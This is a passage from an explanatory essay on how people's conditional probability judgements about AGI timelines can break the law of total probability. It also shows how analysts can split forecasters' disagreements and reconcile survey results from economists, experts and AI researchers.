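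The effect can also go the other way. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people lower their estimates when the description names an unlikely part of the event and leaves the rest unnamed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an unusual example leads people to look for cases that are hard to find. So a question about AGI built by simulating a human brain could make AGI seem less likely.

It is unclear how much this effect matters in forecasting. If supposing C reliably made U more believable, the participants in *Naive Probability* should have given a higher P(U|C) than P(U) when C seemed to favour U, and on average they did not. But they answered quickly, so they had little time to picture anything. The effect might be stronger for an expert who spends half an hour on a scenario.

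### Consistent beliefs reported with random error

In the theory of random error that Costello and Watts propose, a person estimates a probability by recalling past episodes and counting those in which the event happened. Each time, there is a small chance, d, of misreading the episode, so that an event that happened counts as one that did not, or the reverse. If the person's true belief is P, the average estimate is:

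(1 − 2d) × P + d

If d is 10%, a belief of 2% produces an average estimate of 11.6%, and a belief of 98% produces one of 88.4%. A belief of 50% stays at 50% on average. The errors don't cancel for a rare event because far more episodes lack the event than contain it, so more are misread as containing it than the reverse.

This theory, which Costello and Watts call "probability theory plus noise", implies that people's probabilities for the parts of an event will add up to more than their probability for the whole. Misreading raises the total for the parts by more than it raises the figure for the whole, and with two parts the average excess is d. A d of around 10% would account for the excess in the second shape experiment by Zhao and colleagues. In its simple form, at least, the theory does not fit their forecasts of real events nearly as well. The 39-point excess there would require a d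 of 39%, which would keep every average answer between 39% and 61%, but the actual averages were more spread out.

The theory has a different implication for conditional questions. *Surprisingly Rational* does not cover them, but *A model of conditional probability judgment* extends the theory to them. To estimate P(U|C), the person takes the episodes they have read as C and counts how many of those they also read as U. They read every U episode as either C or not-C, so the two groups add up to all the episodes they read as U, even if some are misread. The law of total probability therefore still holds on average.

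In the test, sixty students estimated probabilities for pairs of weather conditions in Ireland, such as cold and rainy. Their estimates included the chance of cold, of cold if it rains, and of cold if it does not. Across two groups given different pairs, the average probability recombined from the conditional estimates was within 2 points of the average probability they stated directly. The students also estimated the chance of cold with rain and of cold without rain. For estimates of this kind, the two parts added up to 25 points more than the stated probability of the single condition in one group and 28 points more in the other.

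If this is right, the average gaps in the shape experiments come from asking people for joint probabilities, such as the share of shapes that are both red and square. The gaps of people who give conditional probabilities, as Ana did, should average zero. But the students' individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so gaps as large as Ana's were common.

Zhu and colleagues instead explain the pull towards 50% as a correction for small samples. Someone who has imagined ten futures and found AGI in none of them should not conclude that AGI is impossible. A sensible correction is to add a fixed number of made-up cases to each side. Adding one future with AGI and one without gives an estimate of 1 in 12, or about 8%. Zhu and colleagues call someone who reasons this way a Bayesian sampler. A Bayesian sampler's answers are less coherent than raw counts from one sample, but they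 are usually more accurate.

For a single event, the two theories predict the same average answers. They differ on conditional questions, because the Bayesian sampler applies the correction directly to each conditional probability. The table shows a person's coherent beliefs about a candidate that is unlikely but would change the forecast a lot. The last two columns give this person's average answers under each theory, with the same pull towards 50% (d = 10%) in both.

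| | True belief | Answer under the noise theory | Answer under the Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| P(U given C) | 60% | 38% | 58% |
| P(U given not-C) | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| P(U) | 15% | 22% | 22% |
| Recombined P(U) | 15% | 22% | 25% |

The Bayesian sampler's answers have a gap because the 18% for P(C) gives too much weight to the futures in which U is likely. In general, the formula that Zhu and colleagues derive for the average difference between the recombined and the stated P(U) simplifies to:

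d × (1 − 2d) × [P(U|C) − P(U|not-C)] × [1 − 2 × P(C)]

The probabilities in the formula are the person's true beliefs. In the example, the formula gives a gap of 3.2 points. The predicted gap is largest for candidates that are very unlikely or very likely and have a strong effect on U, and it never exceeds 12.5 points. It is close to zero for a candidate like Ana's, which is 40% likely and hardly affects her forecast. So neither theory would explain her 12-point gap except as random scatter around the average.

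Under the noise theory, the answers in the table fit together perfectly but are still misleading. C changes the forecast by 50 points in the person's true beliefs but by about 20 in the stated answers. This kind of random error can make a real crux look weaker without leaving any average gap.

Zhu and colleagues tested the theories with pairs of strongly related weather words. They asked 59 students about "icy" and "frosty", which are both unlikely on a random day in England, and about "normal" and "typical", which are both likely. Of the four averages that directly test the law of total probability, three differed reliably from zero, in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicts and the noise theory does not. For icy and frosty weather, the recombined probabilities were higher than the stated ones.

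For 84 other students, who judged more weakly related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy", the averages were close to zero, as both theories predict. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the theories to each student's average answers, the Bayesian sampler did better for about two thirds of the students. It lost that advantage when they fitted individual answers and allowed the number of cases people imagine to be large. The evidence therefore favours the Bayesian sampler for average conditional judgements, but it all comes from students' estimates of familiar weather, of which they can remember many cases.

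Powell (2023) notes in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* that both theories are meant to explain the errors while assuming that people's underlying beliefs are probabilistic. If either is right, answers that break the law do not show that a person's beliefs about AGI are incoherent, because the inconsistency may arise when the person turns those beliefs into numbers.

### Learning that something happened and making it happen

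A forecaster can read "How likely is AGI by 2035 if C happens?" in two ways. On the evidential reading, she supposes she has learned that C happened and takes into account whatever else she could infer from it about the world. On the causal reading, she supposes that someone made C happen and everything else up to then stayed the same. Conditional probability uses the evidential reading.

The answers can point in opposite directions. Let C be that the US government passes a strict licensing law for large AI models by 2028. An invented forecaster, Farah, thinks that the law would slow developers down. She also thinks that Congress is much more likely to pass it if AI is advancing fast enough to alarm people. Her beliefs about 1,000 futures are as follows:

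| AI progress up to 2028 | Licensing law | Futures | Futures with AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | 180 | 90 |
| Fast | No | 120 | 72 |
| Slow | Yes | 70 | 7 |
| Slow | No | 630 | 126 |

AGI arrives in 295 of the 1,000 futures, so her P(U) is 29.5%. The law passes in 250 futures, and AGI arrives in 97 of those, or about 39%. AGI arrives in 198 of the 750 futures without the law, or about 26%. If Farah learned that the law had passed, she should raise her forecast, because the news would suggest that progress had been fast.

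Suppose someone could impose the law regardless of the state of AI. Progress would still be fast in 300 futures and slow in 700. With the law, AGI would arrive in 50% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones, or 22% overall. Without it, the figures would be 60% and 20%, or 32% overall. On the causal reading, the law makes AGI 10 percentage points less likely, while on the evidential reading it is a sign that AGI is about 12 points more likely.

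The coherence check cannot catch this misreading. Farah's P(C) is 25%, so if she gives the causal answers, her recombined probability is 0.25 × 22% + 0.75 × 32% = 29.5%, which equals her stated P(U). The match is exact because the law lowers the chance of AGI by 10 points whether progress is fast or slow. If the effect differed between the two cases, the recombined probability would usually differ from P(U), but the gap could be small.

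A gap does appear if she mixes the readings. She might read the question about the law causally, because people choose to pass laws, and the question about no law evidentially, because she expects no law to pass. Her answers are then 22% and 26%, both below her P(U), and her coherence gap is about +4 points. If she swaps the readings, her answers are 39% and 32%, and the gap is about −4 points.

Both readings are rational. A government deciding whether to pass the law needs the causal answer, while an analyst looking for cruxes needs the evidential one. The analyst wants to know what Farah would believe once she knew whether the law had passed.

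The experiments on real events do not show how often people make this mistake, because the questions allow both readings. When participants in *Naive Probability* supposed that terrorists had used a nuclear weapon, one participant might have thought the attack would cause a crackdown, while another might have thought it would show how capable terrorists had become. Their forecasts of terrorist activity would differ even if they agreed about everything else.

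### The disjunction effect and quantum models

Some psychologists think the law of total probability is the wrong standard for human judgement. Much of their case concerns choices, in particular the disjunction effect. In a typical example, people have just gambled once and can gamble again on the same terms. Many would do so if they knew they had won the first time, and many would if they knew they had lost, but fewer are willing when they do not yet know the result.

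Suppose that 70% of people accept the second gamble after a win, 60% after a loss, and 40% when they don't know. The 40% is outside the range from 60% to 70%, just as Ana's P(U) is outside the range of her conditionals. But these invented percentages, like the best-known figures for the disjunction effect, are shares of people who chose an option, not probabilities that anyone stated. The effect suggests that people can find it hard to act without a clear reason, such as winnings to play with or a loss to recover. It is weak evidence about whether a forecaster's P(U) will fall between her two conditionals.

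Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, discuss the disjunction effect and several other puzzles that quantum probability might explain. Quantum models of judgement borrow the mathematics of quantum physics. The ones that Busemeyer and colleagues use do not assume that the brain is a quantum device.

Busemeyer and colleagues explain that ordinary probability theory assumes a single set of possibilities that covers every question, like the 100 futures we used for Ana. Quantum models drop this assumption. When a person thinks about whether C will happen, their state of mind changes, and they then judge U from a different starting point. The law of total probability gains an extra term:

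P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not-C) × P(U|not-C) + interference

The interference term can be positive or negative, and its size is at most twice the square root of the product of the other two terms. For Ana, those terms are 14% and 18%, so the interference can be anything from −32 to +32 points, and a value of −12 reproduces her answers. But the model could have matched any P(U) from under 1% to nearly 64%, so matching hers explains little. Blutner and beim Graben, who favour the quantum approach, also object that its extra parameters can be fitted to data without explaining the data, and they look for deeper reasons to adopt it.

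The quantum approach does give a good reason to look at the order of the questions. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people overestimate the chance of two events both happening, and that the error is larger when they judge this chance before judging each event separately than when they judge it afterwards. Ordinary probability theory can accommodate this too, since someone who has just called an event 20% likely can see that it would be odd to give 30% to that event happening together with another.

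### Telling the causes apart

An analyst can rarely identify the cause from one set of four answers. Both of Ana's conditionals are above her P(U), perhaps because she neglected the base rate, pictured two convincing scenarios, mixed the causal and evidential readings, or made random errors. The analyst needs more answers from her, and the table lists what to look for.

| Cause | Pattern in the four answers | Further evidence for it |
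|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | P(U given C) is much too far from P(U). The gap is usually negative when U is unlikely and positive when U is likely. | The person gives about 50% when C has no bearing on U. |
| Inverse fallacy | The two conditionals add up to about 100%. | P(U given C) is about the same as the person's P(C given U), for several candidates. |
| Picturing a scenario | Both conditionals are above P(U), or both are below it if the scenario is an odd one. | The conditionals change when the analyst adds or removes detail without changing the event. |
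| Random error | The gap can have either sign. | The gap changes when the person answers again later, and the average over many questions is near zero. |
| Bayesian sampler's correction | The average gap is small. It is negative if C is unlikely and raises U. | The gap keeps its sign over repeated answers and is largest for strong candidates with a very low or very high P(C). |
| Causal reading | There may be no gap. If the person mixes the readings, both conditionals can be on the same side of P(U). | The person explains what C would bring about, but not what it would be a sign of. |
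| Quantum interference | The gap can have either sign and almost any size. | The gap changes with the order of the questions, though other causes can produce this too. |

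## Finding the source of a disagreement over AGI dates

Ana gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 20%. Suppose Ben, whose earlier answers came to 17%, now gives it 60%. They may disagree about whether compute will keep growing, how likely AGI by 2035 is if it does, or how likely it is if it doesn't. Some of the gap may also exist only because Ana's answers are inconsistent.

### Splitting the gap between two forecasters

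| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| AGI by 2035 if it does | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| AGI by 2035 if it does not | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| AGI by 2035, recombined | 32% | 60% | |
| AGI by 2035, as stated | 20% | 60% | |

Ben's answers are coherent, and Ana's have a coherence gap of −12 points. To split the 40 points between them, an analyst takes each difference between their answers and multiplies it by how much that answer matters, using the average of the two people's figures as the weight:

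- Ben's P(C) is 40 points higher. This matters only as far as C changes the forecast, which it does by 5 points for Ana and 25 for Ben, or 15 on average. The part due to P(C) is 0.40 × 15, or 6 points.
- Ben's P(U|C) is 30 points higher. It applies in the futures where compute keeps growing, which are 60% of futures on average, so this part is 18 points.
- Ben's P(U|not-C) is 10 points higher and applies in the other 40%, which gives 4 points.
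- Ben's coherence gap is 0 and Ana's is −12. The difference, 12 points, is the remainder due to incoherence.

The four parts add up to 40 points. Only 6 of those come from Ana and Ben's disagreement about whether compute growth will continue, even though Ben thinks this is twice as likely as Ana does. They would get further by discussing why he expects so much more from continued growth than she does.

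Using averages as weights is a convention. With Ana's figures as weights, the P(C) part would be 2 points, and with Ben's it would be 10. Averaging treats the two people equally and makes the parts add up exactly. It gives the same result as replacing Ana's answers with Ben's one at a time and averaging over every possible order. The analyst should still check how much each part depends on the choice of weights. Here the P(U|C) part ranges from 12 to 24 points and is the largest of the three under either person's weights.

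In 2028 Ana and Ben will find out whether compute kept growing, which will settle their disagreement about P(C). Assuming both keep their stated conditional probabilities, they will then be 30 points apart if growth continued and 10 points apart if it did not.

The parts can also have opposite signs, so two people who give the same forecast may disagree about P(C) and both conditionals. Suppose one person thinks C is 80% likely and gives conditionals of 35% if C is true and 10% if it is false, while another thinks C is 20% likely and gives conditionals of 70% and 20%. Both forecasts are 30%. Compared with the first person's forecast, the second person's lower P(C) subtracts 22.5 points, and the higher conditionals add 17.5 and 5 points.

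### What happens to the remainder

The 12-point remainder is not a disagreement about the world. Ana could remove it by changing any of several answers, and the rest of the split depends on which one she changes:

| What Ana changes | Total gap | Due to P(C) | Due to P(U given C) | Due to P(U given not-C) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 6 | 18 | 4 | 12 |
| Raises P(U) to 32% | 28 | 6 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
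| Lowers P(U given not-C) to 10% | 40 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Lowers both conditionals by 12 points | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 | 0 |

Nearly a third of the disagreement disappears if she decides that her 20% was careless, but all of it remains if she decides instead that her conditional forecasts were too high.

An analyst who never asked Ana for P(U|not-C), and calculated it from her other answers, would get the third row without knowing there was a choice. The 12 points would no longer appear separately, but would be included in the parts due to P(C) and P(U|not-C), which become 10 and 12. The analyst would then report that Ana and Ben disagree strongly about what happens if growth stalls, when their own answers to that question are only 10 points apart.

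Random error alone could produce a remainder this large. If each of the eight answers had an independent error of about 10 points, the remainder would typically be about 18 points.

### The same question for a group of economists

Some surveys now ask for forecasts under specified scenarios, partly to find out where people disagree. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of AI in several hypothetical scenarios. A much larger survey also asked for unconditional forecasts and the probability of each scenario, so we can check whether the conditional forecasts, weighted by those probabilities, match the unconditional ones.

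For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents then forecast economic growth and other outcomes in each scenario and overall.

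The survey partly tested Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that people who disagree about AI and growth disagree mainly about the AI, not the economics. Karger and colleagues illustrate such a disagreement with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Their overall forecasts are 4.4% and about 2.8%. If we split this gap of 1.6 percentage points the same way we split Ana and Ben's, the probability of rapid progress contributes 1.4 points and growth with rapid progress contributes 0.5, while growth without it reduces the gap by 0.3.

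The real economists' forecasts were quite different. Karger and colleagues attribute about 84% of the variance in the pooled forecasts of 2030 growth to each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% comes from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI will reach.

The last figure is small because the scenarios barely change the economists' forecasts. Their median forecast for annual growth is 2.0% under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds only 0.13 percentage points to expected growth. In contrast, the middle half of their forecasts under rapid progress runs from 2.9% to 4.5%. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected slightly less growth from it than the rest did, 3.3% against 3.5%.

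The method has the same weakness as an implied conditional. Karger and colleagues compared rapid progress with slow and moderate progress combined. They had asked for a full range of outcomes only overall and under rapid progress, so they calculated the range for the combined scenario from those two. Any incoherence in an economist's answers therefore carried over into the calculated forecast, where it counts as disagreement about economics. Sometimes the calculation gave a negative variance, which is impossible, and they dropped that set of answers. In their table, the share of sets dropped is about 6% to 16% for economists, depending on the outcome and year, and 22% to 42% for the general public. Their text, however, gives 11% to 21% for economists. They note that the curves they fitted to people's answers may have caused some of these failures.

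Their conclusion probably holds despite this problem. Disagreement about growth under rapid progress, which they asked about directly, makes up 5.6% of the variance by itself, well over ten times the share due to disagreement about AI progress. A second problem is harder to rule out. Economists may have imagined different levels of AI when reading the same description of rapid progress, and the method would count this as disagreement about economics too. Karger and colleagues think the effect was limited, because the written explanations suggest that most people read the scenarios similarly.

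The economists' average probabilities were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. The next table uses these probabilities as weights to combine the median forecasts for several outcomes. The participation figures for 2050 include one for moderate progress that InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* took from the paper.

| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Recombined | Unconditional, as stated |
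|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour productivity growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Labour's share of output, 2050 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

For GDP growth and labour's share, the recombined forecast almost exactly matches the stated one. For the other three, the two differ somewhat, and the stated forecast is closer to the slow scenario than the recombined one is. For productivity, the stated forecast equals the slow forecast, even though the economists gave slow progress less than a 40% chance. They may have underweighted the faster scenarios in their overall forecasts, but the gap could also arise without any mistake, because the law of total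 probability applies to averages and these are medians. If an economist thinks AI-assisted work could become very common, that possibility raises her average forecast more than her median, so her median can be below the recombined figure.

The match is also weaker evidence of coherence than it looks. Group medians can fit together even when individual answers do not, and Karger and colleagues had already removed forecasts with an overall figure outside the range of the same person's figures for the three scenarios.

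The recombined growth figure helps explain an apparent tension between two of the survey's findings, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in a summary with the same title (2026). Economists think moderate or rapid AI progress is 61% likely, yet they expect growth to stay close to its recent trend. They cite slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. They expect these obstacles to limit growth even under rapid progress, so their overall forecast of 2.5% follows from their other answers. A reader who finds that forecast absurdly low probably disagrees with them about what rapid progress would do to growth.

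### Combining date forecasts

People usually argue about when AGI will arrive, so they compare dates, often medians. A person's median date is the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely. The law of total probability extends to dates because it holds separately for every year:

P(AGI by year t) = P(C) × P(AGI by year t|C) + P(not-C) × P(AGI by year t|not-C)

The unconditional distribution is thus a mixture of the two conditional distributions, weighted by P(C) and P(not-C), but the medians do not combine this way. Another invented forecaster, Gita, thinks compute is 60% likely to keep growing. Her median date for AGI is 2032 if it does and 2070 if it does not.

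| AGI by the end of | If compute keeps growing | If it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 2% | 31% |
| 2036 | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| 2047 | 95% | 20% | 65% |
| 2070 | 99% | 50% | 79% |

Gita's overall median is 2036. The weighted average of her two medians is 0.6 × 2032 + 0.4 × 2070, or about 2047, which is 11 years later. Her overall median is early because she is fairly sure AGI would come soon if compute kept growing, and those futures alone account for nearly a 50% chance of AGI by 2036.

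Someone else could give the same P(C) and the same two medians but be less sure of the dates. If he thought AGI by 2050 was 70% likely with continued growth and 20% likely without it, his overall probability would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, so his median would be 2050. Gita's median is 14 years earlier, even though they would give the same answers to three of the four questions an analyst is likely to ask.

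A person's overall median date must lie between their two conditional medians. If the medians pass that test, an analyst who has only medians cannot tell whether the dates fit together. Average dates would combine properly, but anyone who thinks AGI may never arrive has no average date. It is simpler to choose a year, ask for the probability of AGI by then, and split the gap in probabilities as for Ana and Ben.

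### Conditions that headlines leave out

Published forecasts are often conditional even when the headline gives only a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI. The survey, held in April and May 2026, first asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The survey then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

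Suppose one forecaster held exactly these views. In the 20% of futures where the panel never agrees before 2100, the event does not happen by 2050 or by any other date in the century. Her overall probabilities are therefore 80% of the conditional ones:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Her overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional distribution reaches 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts her unconditional median at about 2057. If she were 95% sure that the panel would agree before 2100, her unconditional median would be a year or two after 2050. If she were less than 50% sure, she would have no unconditional median this century, although her conditional median would still be 2050.

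The 80% and the three dates are medians of separate questions and may come from different people, so 2057 is not the experts' unconditional median. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Someone with their numbers would think agreement by 2047 was 40% likely.

The condition concerns what a panel will say, which may differ from whether AGI exists. Panelists could disagree about whether a system meets the definition, or take years to accept that it does. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute has revised an earlier report on the panel because of an error involving one. The economists' scenario probabilities have the same form, since they were asked which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose at the end of 2030.

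The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, depend on a different condition. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published new forecasts in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stating that these assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. In the appendix, they admit that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with other causes, such as government intervention, but some team members had explicitly assumed that there would be none. So even within one team, forecasts may have differed partly because members were answering different questions.

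One of their milestones is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project update, Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Suppose he also thought there was a 30% chance that regulation or something else would slow developers down, and that the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 would be 20% if that happened. His unconditional probability for that date would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. A colleague who agreed with him about everything but reported the unconditional figure would seem to disagree with him by 12 points, and her median date would be after January 2030 instead of before it.

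Anyone converting these forecasts also has to decide whether to treat the condition as evidence about how fast AI is advancing. Governments are probably more likely to leave developers alone if AI is advancing slowly, so learning that nobody had intervened could be reason to expect later dates. The AI Futures Project seems to intend the causal reading, in which nobody intervenes and the technology is otherwise as the forecasters expect.

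The panel's date of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates therefore rest on different assumptions, each of which probably makes the date earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The two groups also define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. When the AI Futures Project compares past AGI forecasts, it defines AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder to achieve in some respects. An analyst has to allow for the different definitions and assumptions before treating the remaining gap as disagreement.

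### How the wording of a question changes the date

The largest surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can matter. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers that used almost all the same questions as AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. It asked some people for the year by which an event would be 50% likely, and others for the probability of the event by a given year.

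Asking researchers when an event will be 50% likely should give answers that match those from asking how likely it is by a fixed date. Anyone whose 50% date is within 40 years should give the event at least a 50% chance in that period, so if the median 50% date is 40 years away, the median probability for 40 years should be 50%. In the 2016 survey, the median 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 40 years away, but the median probability of this happening within 40 years was 30%. Different people answered the two questions, but a 20-point difference between similar groups is hard to explain except by the wording.

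The surveys also described the outcome in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the 2023 results for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and for the full automation of all occupations:

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
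| All occupations can be fully automated | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation. By any date, machines should therefore be at least as likely to be able to do every occupation as to do every task better than people, but the researchers' 50% date for occupations is 69 years later than their date for tasks. This gap is larger than the change in either forecast between 2022 and 2023, which was 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. Both forecasts also assume that science continues without major disruption, a condition that a headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" leaves out.

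The two wordings may have made the researchers think of different obstacles. "Every task" may suggest technical ability, while "all occupations" may bring to mind surgeons, teachers and judges, and the laws and customs that keep people in those jobs. The question was only whether occupations could be automated, so laws and customs should not have affected the answers, but they may have.

If Ana answered as though AGI meant the full automation of labour and Ben as though it meant machines that can do every task, the four-way split would not reveal the difference. A stricter definition lowers P(U), P(U|C) and P(U|not-C) together, so each person's answers could fit together under their own definition. The remainder would then be zero, and the split would show the misunderstanding as disagreement about the two conditionals.

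## How to ask for conditional forecasts

An analyst who wants to know whether compute growth is a crux for Ana must first make several choices, including how to word C, how many numbers to ask for, what form the answers should take and how long to give her to think. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from general-knowledge questions, textbook problems and coloured shapes, not from forecasts about AI, so it supports some choices much better than others.

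### Write a candidate that will resolve

Ana and Ben could both follow AI closely until 2029 and still disagree about whether compute had kept "its current pace", so C needs a number, a date and a source that will settle it. If we take the current pace to be a fourfold increase every year, compute grows 64-fold in three years. C could then be that the largest training run a named public database lists for 2028 used at least 64 times as much compute as the largest it lists for 2025. The analyst would check the database on 1 March 2029.

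McCaslin and colleagues had a team of question writers turn the experts' ideas into forecasting questions, because they thought doing this in the interviews would be a poor use of the experts' time. The writers drafted several versions of each question and considered how much of the expert's idea each version captured, how easily someone could resolve it and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. They also checked whether a version could resolve yes if the event the expert had in mind didn't happen, or no if it did, and they adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was almost certain. One question, about AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms, resolves yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. This process took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues expect that writing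 one or two questions per interview would usually be more efficient.

Every future has to fall under either C or not-C, so the question should state what happens if the database closes. If the analyst would cancel the question in that case, neither conditional covers those futures.

Forecasters can also easily overlook futures in which AGI arrives before C resolves. Suppose AGI arrives before 2029 in 4 of a forecaster's 100 futures and between 2029 and 2035 in another 16. If she imagines herself in March 2029 with AGI yet to arrive, she leaves the first 4 futures out of both conditionals. Her answers will then combine to roughly 16 out of 96, or 17%, although her P(U) is 20%.

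C also must not contain the ultimate question, U. Molly bans candidates whose criteria overlap with U's, such as "AGI arrives and something else happens as well".

The word "if" leaves open whether Ana should suppose that she has learned of C or that someone has made it happen, and the two readings led to opposite answers for Farah's licensing law. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit their questions to events that would cause the outcome, which suits a search for cruxes. One wording for the first reading is "Suppose you learn on 1 March 2029 that C happened, and you learn nothing else about the years in between." The second clause discourages Ana from adding unrelated news, such as a war, but she should still account for whatever she would infer from C. An analyst advising a government on whether to pass a law should instead write "Suppose the government passes this law regardless of how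 AI is developing."

### Ask for the fourth number

The shortest usable form has one question for P(U) and two for each candidate, P(C) and P(U|C). Including P(U|not-C) adds a third question per candidate, so a survey with 13 candidates grows from 27 questions to 40.

Most errors can't be detected without the fourth number. Ana's 20% looks fine until she gives P(U|not-C), which reveals the 12-point gap. Her direct answer is also likely to contain less random error than one calculated from her other three.

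If time is short, the analyst should ask the fourth question at least for the candidates that look strongest, because a careless estimate of P(U) can make a weak candidate look strong. It is also worth asking for P(C|U) for a few candidates, to check whether the person is giving that probability when asked for P(U|C).

### Percentages, tables, counts or multipliers

So far Ana has given her answers as separate percentages. The analyst could instead hand her an empty table and ask her to divide 100% among its four inner cells, each of which holds a joint probability. This is the table that follows from her P(C) and her two conditionals:

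| | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| Compute does not keep growing | 18% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 32% | 68% | 100% |

Her stated 20% has no place here. To keep it, she would have to move 12 points from the first column to the second.

Tables like this make answers more consistent. Moskowitz and Sarin found that a joint table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent conditional probabilities. In *Conditional Versus Joint Probability Assessments*, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1984) found the same for joint probabilities, which people also often get wrong without a table. Tables probably help because people have to make the cells add up. Without that constraint, the students in the shape experiments gave estimates for the parts that added up to more than their estimate for the whole.

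Joint questions may be easier than conditional ones, though the evidence is mixed. *In What Sense is P(A|B) P(B) = P(A,B)?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which 60 students watched a simulated vending machine dispense 20 sweets of two colours and two shapes, then estimated the percentages of each kind. Converted from the logarithms reported in the paper, the typical error was about 8 percentage points for conditional questions and 4 to 5 for the others. But in one condition only about 10% of the sweets were red, so students estimating the share of circles among the red sweets had seen only about two of them. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the conditional answers were close to the truth and the joint ones were too high.

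Asking for a table can also bias the answers. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) shows that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for all the events listed, which for four cells means 25% each. This distorts the answers most when a candidate is unlikely but important. Suppose someone thinks C is 5% likely and gives U an 80% chance with C and a 10% chance without it. She should put 4% in the cell for C with U and 1% in the cell for C without U. If she moves every cell a fifth of the way towards 25%, those two become 8.2% and 5.8%. Her P(C) nearly triples to 14%, and her P(U|C) falls from 80% to 59%. If she answered the conditional question separately and moved a fifth of the way towards 50%, she would still say 74%.

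Ana can also fill in the same table with counts. Out of 1,000 futures, her cells hold 140, 180, 260 and 420. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies when each is stated as part of a larger count, as in "140 of the 400 futures with continued growth". *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes them as one of the most tested aids to reasoning with Bayes' theorem. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, in which 24% of people solved textbook problems like the mammogram one when the numbers were counts, compared with 4% when they were probabilities.

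*Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compares counts with percentages, both in plain text and in a tree diagram that splits the whole group in two and then splits each part again:

| Format | Correct answers | Median time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages in text | 6% | 4 min 36 s |
| Percentages in a tree | 22% | 5 min 0 s |
| Counts in text | 42% | 4 min 36 s |
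| Counts in a tree | 60% | 2 min 56 s |

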